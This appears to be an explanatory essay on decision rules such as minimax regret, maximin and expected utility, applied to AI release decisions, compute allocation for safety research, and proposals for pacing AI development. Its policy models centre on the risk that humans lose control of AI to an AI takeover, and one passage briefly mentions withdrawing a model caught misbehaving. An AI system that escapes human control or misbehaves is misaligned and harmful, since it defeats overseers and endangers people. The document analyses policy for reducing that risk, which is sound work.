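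The example is extreme, because a fair coin would almost never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly. But in simulated trials with 1,000 patients, Lim and Park find cases where the rule keeps the old treatment and an ordinary statistical test favours the new one, and these cases occur often enough to matter. They are most common when recovery rates are close to 0 or 100 percent. Their second example involves two studies of a policy, one from a population very like the target and one from a population less like it. Under certain conditions, the minimax-regret rule ignores the second study entirely. It can then reject the policy because the closer study found a tiny negative effect, even though the other found a benefit so large that the policy still looks worthwhile after a generous allowance for the difference between the populations.

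### What consistency costs

The company could bind itself in advance, for instance by signing a contract that requires it to release any system that passes. This would keep the plan's worst-case regret at a low 50, but the company would have to follow the plan even when doing so looks wrong. A doctor bound by the rule in Stoye's example would have to give patients a treatment that cures 55 percent of them instead of one that cures 99 percent. The board of an AI company would have to release a system while some of its members could still defend a 15 percent estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Binding commitments are also hard to find. Lim and Park mention that drug regulators publish their conditions for approval but may still reject a drug that meets all of them.

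If the company cannot bind itself, it can plan backwards. It foresees that it will hold even after a pass, so it rules out "test, then release". It can still release now, with a worst expected regret of 750, or hold, with 99 whether or not it tests. It therefore holds, and it won't run the test if the test costs anything. Planning this way means it never has to break a plan, but it accepts nearly twice the worst expected regret of "test, then release" and forgoes a useful test.

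A third remedy is to make the set of priors *rectangular*, which means that it contains every prior formed by combining one member's probabilities for the results with other members' beliefs after each result. The worst case for a whole plan then always matches the worst cases after each result, so the decision maker still wants to follow the plan once a result is known. Epstein and Martin Schneider proved this for worst-case expected utility in 2003, and Hayashi proved a similar result for regret.

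The company would thus have to combine the 99 percent chance of a pass from its most optimistic prior with the 15.3 percent chance of danger after a pass from its most pessimistic one. Together these imply that the test misses 94 percent of dangerous systems, although the company knows that the test misses 6 percent. Under the enlarged set, the worst expected regret of testing and then releasing rises from 50 to about 168, so the company holds from the start. Its choices are now consistent, but they rely on a belief that it knows to be false.

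Lim and Park propose a milder version in which the decision maker assigns a single probability to each possible result, applies a worst-case rule to whatever range of beliefs seems reasonable after that result, and chooses the plan that does best on average over the results. Someone with long experience of similar studies may well be able to predict results without having a defensible prior about their causes. In the release example, though, the chance of a pass is 1 − 0.94p, so a company that could assign that chance a single value would also have a single value for p.

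### Low total regret and a single catastrophe

Machine learning researchers often use "regret" to mean *cumulative regret*, the total amount by which a learner falls short of a well-informed benchmark over many rounds. If this total grows slowly, the learner does almost as well as the benchmark on average, but a single enormous failure is still possible.

Ho (2026) proves this in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* for a very simple machine whose state should stay close to zero. At each step, the state is multiplied by an unknown constant between −Δ and Δ, the controller adds a correction, and a disturbance pushes the result by up to 1 in either direction. The best any controller can guarantee is that the state never moves more than 1 + Δ from zero. If Δ is 4, for example, the disturbance can move the state from 0 to 1 without revealing anything about the constant, and the next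 step can carry it to 5. A jump that large reveals the constant, and the controller can cancel its effect from then on. The best controller never experiments, but keeps track of which constants fit the data so far and acts as if the middle one were true.

Ho then adds experiments to this controller, each larger than the last, at longer and longer intervals. If each step on which the state strays noticeably beyond 1 counts as one mistake, the controller's regret hardly grows. On one schedule, the first 4.3 billion steps contain only five experiments, which together cause at most 15 mistakes in addition to a limited number early on. But the experiments grow without limit, and so does the largest deviation. If regret instead counts the size of each deviation, then with a suitable schedule it grows only with the square root of the number of steps, while the largest deviation still has no bound.

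But the controller with the best guarantee can score poorly on this measure. If Δ is 4 and the true constant is 1, a single early disturbance of 0.2 leaves the state at 0.2 permanently. The deviation is too small to reveal the constant, so the controller never corrects it, and its cumulative regret rises by 0.2 at every step.

These proofs cover a machine with a single state variable, and the exact answer for more complicated machines is unknown. The warning about averages applies more widely, since a developer with 999 harmless releases and one fatal one has made a mistake only 0.1 percent of the time. Online learning also relies on many later rounds to average out early errors, and an extinction would leave no later rounds.

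## What the rules recommend in worked models and in real decisions

The release example has two states and three policies. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies minimax regret to a problem with 13 states and 11,804 policies. Maximin would recommend the same policy as minimax regret in that problem, and so would expected utility under any prior confined to ten of the 13 states. That policy still leaves a catastrophe more likely than not in most of the states.

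### Dividing a developer's compute

Gan models a single AI company during the period in Lifland and colleagues' example, from fully automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts. At full speed, the company gives 50 percent of its compute (its chips and the power to run them) to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The period then lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI, as in their example.

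The danger in any month is

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of building a stronger one) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. If the hazards over the whole period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later danger. At the usual 5 percent share, a month of safety research removes about 8 percent of it. Half of this learning needs no compute of its own, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising the share from 5 to 14.8 percent therefore speeds up learning by only 36 percent.

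A regulator chooses the split that makes catastrophe least likely, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the company.

With these limits, the regulator doesn't have to weigh risk against services, so the best split doesn't depend on the 75 percent figure. If the true figure is 25 or 5 percent, every hazard shrinks in proportion and the ranking stays the same. The probability still matters for deciding how large the budget should be. For the same loss of services, the best plan Gan found that takes compute only from customers cuts the risk by 24 points if it starts at 75 percent, but by only 2.4 points if it starts at 5 percent. Someone who believes the lower figure might well refuse to accept that loss.

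Much of the paper concerns where the extra safety compute should come from. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so each unit cuts 25 percent more hazard than a unit taken from customers. But it also postpones the day when the company no longer needs compute for capability research. If that compute can then serve customers at once, which Gan calls "full redeployment", their share jumps from 45 to 95 percent. Delaying that gain is a large loss, so it is better to take the safety compute from customers. With "no redeployment", customers stay at 45 percent, so delay loses little and it is better to take the compute from capability research. The two sources are equally good if the customer share is 63.5 percent after the period ends.

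If the compute for safety research is taken from customers and the split never changes, the best plan lowers the risk from 75 to 57.7 percent. Spending the safety compute early lowers it to 51.0 percent. That plan starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent halfway through capability development. Spending early works better because the knowledge gained protects against nearly all the danger still to come, and because taking compute from customers sacrifices less while models are weaker and the company has fewer chips.

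Which activity should give up compute for the extra safety work depends on how the company already divides its compute. If capability research takes more than 64 percent, the compute should come from there whatever happens afterwards. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from those accounts that the company should free up the compute by slowing capability work. However, the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64 percent.

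### Thirteen ways safety research might work

All of this assumes that the regulator knows how much protection safety research buys. Gan then drops that assumption and considers 13 "technologies", which are the states. The policies are fixed splits of compute, in steps of half a percentage point. Writing P for the probability of catastrophe,

regret of a split in a technology = P with that split − lowest P among the splits that meet both limits in that technology.

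The regulator must commit to one split that meets both limits in all 13 technologies. With full redeployment, the minimax-regret split is 50 percent for capability research, 14.5 percent for safety and 35.5 percent for customers.

| Technology | Risk at full speed | Risk with the chosen split | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted to the 75 percent example | 75.00% | 58.05% | 0.00 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.92% | 96.75% | 0.00 |
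| Half as productive | 93.54% | 88.38% | 0.00 |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.11% | 30.71% | 0.00 |
| Productivity triples as models improve | 77.93% | 62.49% | 0.00 |
| Early knowledge loses half its value | 87.37% | 77.08% | 0.00 |
| Safety work benefits from growing compute | 59.22% | 35.23% | 0.00 |
| A quarter of the final danger persists afterwards | 95.60% | 84.68% | 0.00 |
| All of the final danger persists afterwards | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0.00 |
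| Half as productive, but rising; early knowledge fades | 96.71% | 94.46% | 0.00 |
| Safety work also speeds capability | 75.00% | 58.68% | 5.44 |
| The same, and safety work benefits from growing compute | 59.22% | 36.18% | 5.90 |
| The same as two rows above, but weak productivity and fading knowledge | 98.64% | 98.06% | 0.24 |

In the first ten technologies, safety work does not speed up capability, and the regulator loses nothing by not knowing which of them is true. The regret in the last three comes from the service budget. When safety work also advances capability, a given split causes less delay and customers lose less. A regulator who knew this would use the savings for more safety work, but one who doesn't know can't, because the larger safety share would break the budget if safety work turned out not to advance capability.

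With no redeployment, the chosen split is 41 percent for capability research, 14 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. Its worst regret is 4.86 points, and its regret in the first ten technologies is at most 0.15. Requiring customers to pay for everything would raise the worst regret to 8.92 points.

Under full redeployment, a prior over the first ten technologies would not change the choice. The cost of a split does not depend on which of the ten is true, so the same splits are affordable in each case. To the two decimals in the table, the chosen split has the lowest risk in every case, so it also has the lowest average risk whatever weights the prior assigns. With no redeployment, a prior could favour a slightly different split, but that split would lower expected risk by at most 0.15 points.

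Maximin selects the same split. Its worst result, 99.25 percent, occurs when all of the final danger persists, and no feasible split does better in that case. Because the rules agree, the exercise can't show which one a regulator should prefer. But it shows that a decision can be easy even when experts disagree widely about the risk, provided the same policy is best in nearly every state.

Gan also finds that learning whether safety work speeds capability would cut the worst regret from 5.90 points to zero, but learning whether safety research is weak would leave it unchanged, because the regulator would choose the same split anyway.

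Regret always depends on which policies are compared, and the zeros here come from a list that contains only constant splits. Under the fitted technology, the plan that spends early leaves a risk of 51.0 percent. Adding it to the list would raise the chosen split's regret in that row from zero to about 7 percentage points, more than its current maximum regret. Gan warns that his bound measures the loss from ignorance only among the splits on his grid.

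### Low regret and high risk

The chosen split leaves the risk of catastrophe above 58 percent for ten of the 13 technologies. For one of them, catastrophe is almost certain and the regret is zero, because nothing else the regulator could afford would have helped. An official told only that a plan had "almost no regret" could easily think it was safe.

Comparing budgets by their worst regret would be even more misleading. If the budget allows customers to lose 69.1 percent of their services instead of 11.5 percent, the worst regret of the chosen split rises from 5.90 to 7.78 points, even though the risk under the fitted technology falls from 58 percent to about 28 percent. Regret rises because the larger budget adds policies to the list, so the chosen split is compared with better alternatives. Regret can help choose a policy within a budget, but the regulator needs the risks themselves to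 decide whether the budget is large enough.

The choice of units also matters, because, as Gan notes, measuring regret in percentage points makes differences look small when the probability of catastrophe is near 100 percent. In the last row of the table, a regret of 0.24 points looks trivial beside the 5.44 points two rows above. But in both rows the informed choice would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about an eighth, from 1.94 to 2.18 percent in the last row and from 41.3 to 46.8 percent in the other. A regulator who measured regret in hazard would treat the two cases as nearly equal, and might choose a different split.

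### The climate precedent

Economists had already tried minimax regret on a problem with the same kind of disagreement. In 2022 Stephen DeCanio, Charles Manski and Alan Sanstad compared 43 climate policies across 42 states, each pairing a climate model with a discount rate. The discount rate sets how much less a loss counts for each year it is in the future. A loss of 1,000 a century from now counts as about 138 today at 2 percent a year, but about 8 at 5 percent. People disagree about the right rate partly on moral grounds, so better climate models would not settle it. Minimax regret led to a policy close to what a planner would choose if sure the rate should be about 2 percent.

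The study is encouraging in one respect, because it produced a definite policy without requiring agreement on a discount rate or a model. But the method suits climate policy better than AI policy. Governments can adjust emissions cuts gradually, and a moderate policy can keep regret moderate in every state of the world. Climate models also share physics that scientists have tested against a long temperature record. AI policy has no such record, and a partial release does not keep regret moderate if a single release is enough to cause disaster.

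### Demanding a guarantee in every case

Minimax regret accepts whatever risk remains under the best feasible policy. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan instead sets a limit on risk first, then asks whether any policy can meet it. A regulator promises that the combined hazard from three companies will never exceed 0.0492 a month, about 1.6 percent per company, and that no capability will arrive more than a year late. Both promises must hold at every level of safety productivity that the regulator can't rule out, so only the lowest of these levels matters.

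No policy can guarantee both promises if the productivity of safety research could be below 0.57 of its fitted value. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To bring the hazard down to the ceiling, safety knowledge S must reach ln 57, or about 4.05. If the companies put all their compute into safety research, S would grow by 0.236 a month at the fitted productivity and reach 4.05 after 17.2 months. Development may take at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay, so reaching 4.05 in time requires at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted productivity.

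Gan also constructs a policy that works when productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. For the first year, all compute goes to safety research and capability does not advance. Compute doubles every six months, so after that year the companies can repeat the original development path with one eighth of their compute instead of half. The rest stays in safety research, and customers get no services until development ends at month 30. The policy gives up 13 percent of the value of services over five years, including all of their value in the first two. It leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe at 0.69 of the fitted productivity and a 2 percent risk at the fitted value. Gan's analysis does not show whether any policy works between 0.57 and 0.69.

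The guaranteed ceiling lowers risk mainly by giving up more services and by using the whole year of delay, so the 8 percent does not show that demanding a guarantee is in itself safer than minimizing regret. The 11.5 percent budget in the other paper is a share of services during the 18 months only, and amounts to about 0.37 percent of five-year services. The guaranteed ceiling requires giving up about 35 times as much.

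The guarantee most resembles worst-case expected utility, since both depend on the most pessimistic figure that nobody can refute. But the guarantee is stricter, because sometimes no policy meets it. A regulator who can't exclude a productivity of half the fitted value gets no recommendation from it, whereas minimax regret would still recommend the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

The value of evidence about the productivity of safety research also differs between the two papers. It has no value for the fixed split, because learning that safety research is weak doesn't change which split is best. It can, however, change whether any split meets the guarantee. Ruling out productivity below 0.69 makes the guarantee achievable, and ruling out everything below the fitted value reduces the share of five-year services given up from 13 to 4.1 percent. The policy that gives up less leaves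 an 8 percent risk at the fitted productivity, compared with 2 percent under the other policy.

### A proposed ceiling of 1 percent a month

Gan's ceiling is based on a real proposal. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues set out four ways for the American government to slow AI development:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models
- minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish
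- a ban on using any model less than about nine months old to help with AI research
- a limit on risk, for example 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors

They would start with the simplest option and work towards the limit on risk, which they consider the best if a government can run it competently.

The 1 percent comes from the same example, in which regulation leaves a takeover risk of about 40 percent, shared among three companies. If each runs a risk of 1 percent a month, their combined risk reaches 40 percent after 17 months. If development takes a further year, as the delay is meant to allow, it reaches about 60 percent after 30 months, so the 1 percent figure is only a rough guide. Lifland and colleagues treat it as an average and would set the monthly maximum higher, because the early stages may be less risky than the later ones. They admit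 that it is enormously high compared with other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. One percent a month is roughly 14,000 times that rate per hour, and a takeover would be far worse than a plane crash.

The cap on risk is closer to expected utility than to a worst-case rule, because the government would take a weighted average of the assessors' estimates. Suppose three assessors with equal weights put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.4 and 2.2 percent. The average is 0.9 percent, so the company may continue. A worst-case rule would use the 2.2 percent estimate and stop it. As with averaging priors, someone has to choose the weights.

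The ceiling on risk that Lifland and colleagues propose also faintly resembles regret. They suggest setting it at the level of risk the United States could achieve by acting alone, which compares a company with what is attainable rather than with zero risk. Unlike regret, the ceiling leaves out forgone benefits. They defend it on more practical grounds, because they care about speed only for the risk it brings, and a ceiling makes companies slow down only when that reduces danger. It also rewards a company for using a safer but less efficient design, or for withdrawing a model caught misbehaving.

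In Gan's model, a ceiling that delays development by 12 months at the fitted productivity delays it by 25 months at half that productivity and by 52 months at a quarter. Lifland and colleagues think China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so if productivity were that low, the government would have to give up either the ceiling or its lead over China. Fixed compute shares cause the same delay whatever the productivity, but they leave the level of risk uncertain.

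Gan compares these proposals in ten versions of the safety technology, adjusting each to use a year of delay. He also includes a pause during which the research compute goes to safety.

| Proposal | Smallest benefit | Largest benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Pause with safety research | risk falls 21 points | risk falls 68 points |
| Minimum compute shares | risk falls 15 points | risk falls 71 points |
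| Older models for AI research | risk rises 12 points | risk falls 36 points |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | risk rises 24 points | risk falls 74 points |

Looking only at the worst version favors the pause, and looking only at the best favors the ceiling. Minimax regret compares the proposals within each version, so it requires more than these best and worst results. The ceiling does badly when it leaves companies with an already dangerous model for a long time, and well when stronger models make safety research more productive. Lifland and colleagues expect stronger models to have this effect, so they want most of the delay to come late.

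### What the arguments about pacing turn on

Larsen and Dean, who co-wrote that proposal, have since put forward a simpler measure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Auditors would verify how companies use their compute, and most of it would be moved away from capability research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on research from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year, but that this would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover. They want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. Like Gan's fixed split, the measure could be the best one available and still leave the outcome in serious doubt.

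In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower gains in AI capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His sequel outlines legislation that includes speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, answers that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. Under his proposal, if talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing.

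Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. They disagree about how productive a year of safety work is and about what China would do. Those disagreements could easily put two people on opposite sides even if both used expected utility or both used maximin.

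A third group favours measures that seem worthwhile whoever is right. The Institute for Progress (IFP) finds evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but less understanding of how much that would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It still supports some preparation, because the direct risks are serious and a political backlash might produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on data centres. This reasoning follows the idea behind minimax regret, since it counts the harm from too much regulation as well as from too little.

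Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* uses the term "low-regret," which in ordinary speech describes a measure that does little harm if it proves unnecessary. Decision theory also counts the loss if the measure proves inadequate. Suppose the company in the release example publishes a safety report, at a loss of 1, and then releases the system at once. If the system is safe, the regret is 1. If it is dangerous and the report changes nothing, the regret is 1001, the highest of any policy on the list. A measure that does little harm has low regret only if nothing much stronger turns out to be necessary, or if it makes a stronger measure possible later. Preparing for a pause may meet the second condition because it keeps the option of pausing open.

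### Safeguards against a danger nobody can rule out

AI developers have already taken precautions because they could not rule out a danger. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3. These included tighter protection against theft of the model and measures to stop people using it to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It did so because it could no longer clearly rule out the need for these safeguards, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them. In July 2025 OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

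Both companies' decisions to release their products do not fit maximin, although the phrase "cannot rule out" suggests that rule. A company that considered only the worst outcome would have held the products back. A variation on the release example shows which rules do fit. Suppose safeguards cost 5 if the system is safe and prevent 95 percent of the harm if it is dangerous.

| Policy | Utility if safe | Utility if dangerous | Largest regret |
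|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 100 | −1000 | 1000 |
| Release with safeguards | 95 | −50 | 50 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin recommends holding, while minimax regret recommends releasing with safeguards. Expected utility also recommends releasing with safeguards if the probability of danger is between about 0.5 and 66 percent, and worst-case expected utility does if the highest probability the company can't exclude is in that range. An outsider who sees a company add safeguards therefore can't tell which of the last three rules it followed, or whether it followed any. Calling the decision an application of minimax regret is an interpretation, although a reasonable one.

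The words describe a trigger more than a rule. Nobody can rule out every danger from a capable model, so a developer needs to say in advance which dangers it must rule out and how convincing the evidence must be. In May 2025 Anthropic ruled out the need for its next level of safeguards, which shows that it was not treating every conceivable danger as a real possibility. The developer still sets these standards itself, and it has a commercial interest in what they are.

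According to Gan, Anthropic stated in a registration statement filed with the American securities regulator in October 2026 that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities. Delay resembles "test first", and limited availability resembles a release to a share of users, which greatly reduces the danger only if harm grows with the number of users.

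The burden of proof is reversed when the decision is whether to stop altogether. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. A developer may therefore add safeguards because it cannot show that its system is safe, and still continue until it has proof of danger. The two standards can be consistent. In the table above, an expected-utility maximizer adds safeguards once the probability of danger passes 0.5 percent but stops only above 66 percent.

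The right gap between the two standards depends on the size of the loss. If a disaster means a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, releasing a dangerous system with safeguards has a utility of −500. An expected-utility maximizer should then hold the release once the probability of danger reaches about 16 percent, while minimax regret recommends holding it at any probability. A developer who waits for strong evidence of danger before holding a release is therefore making an assumption about the size of the loss as well as its probability.
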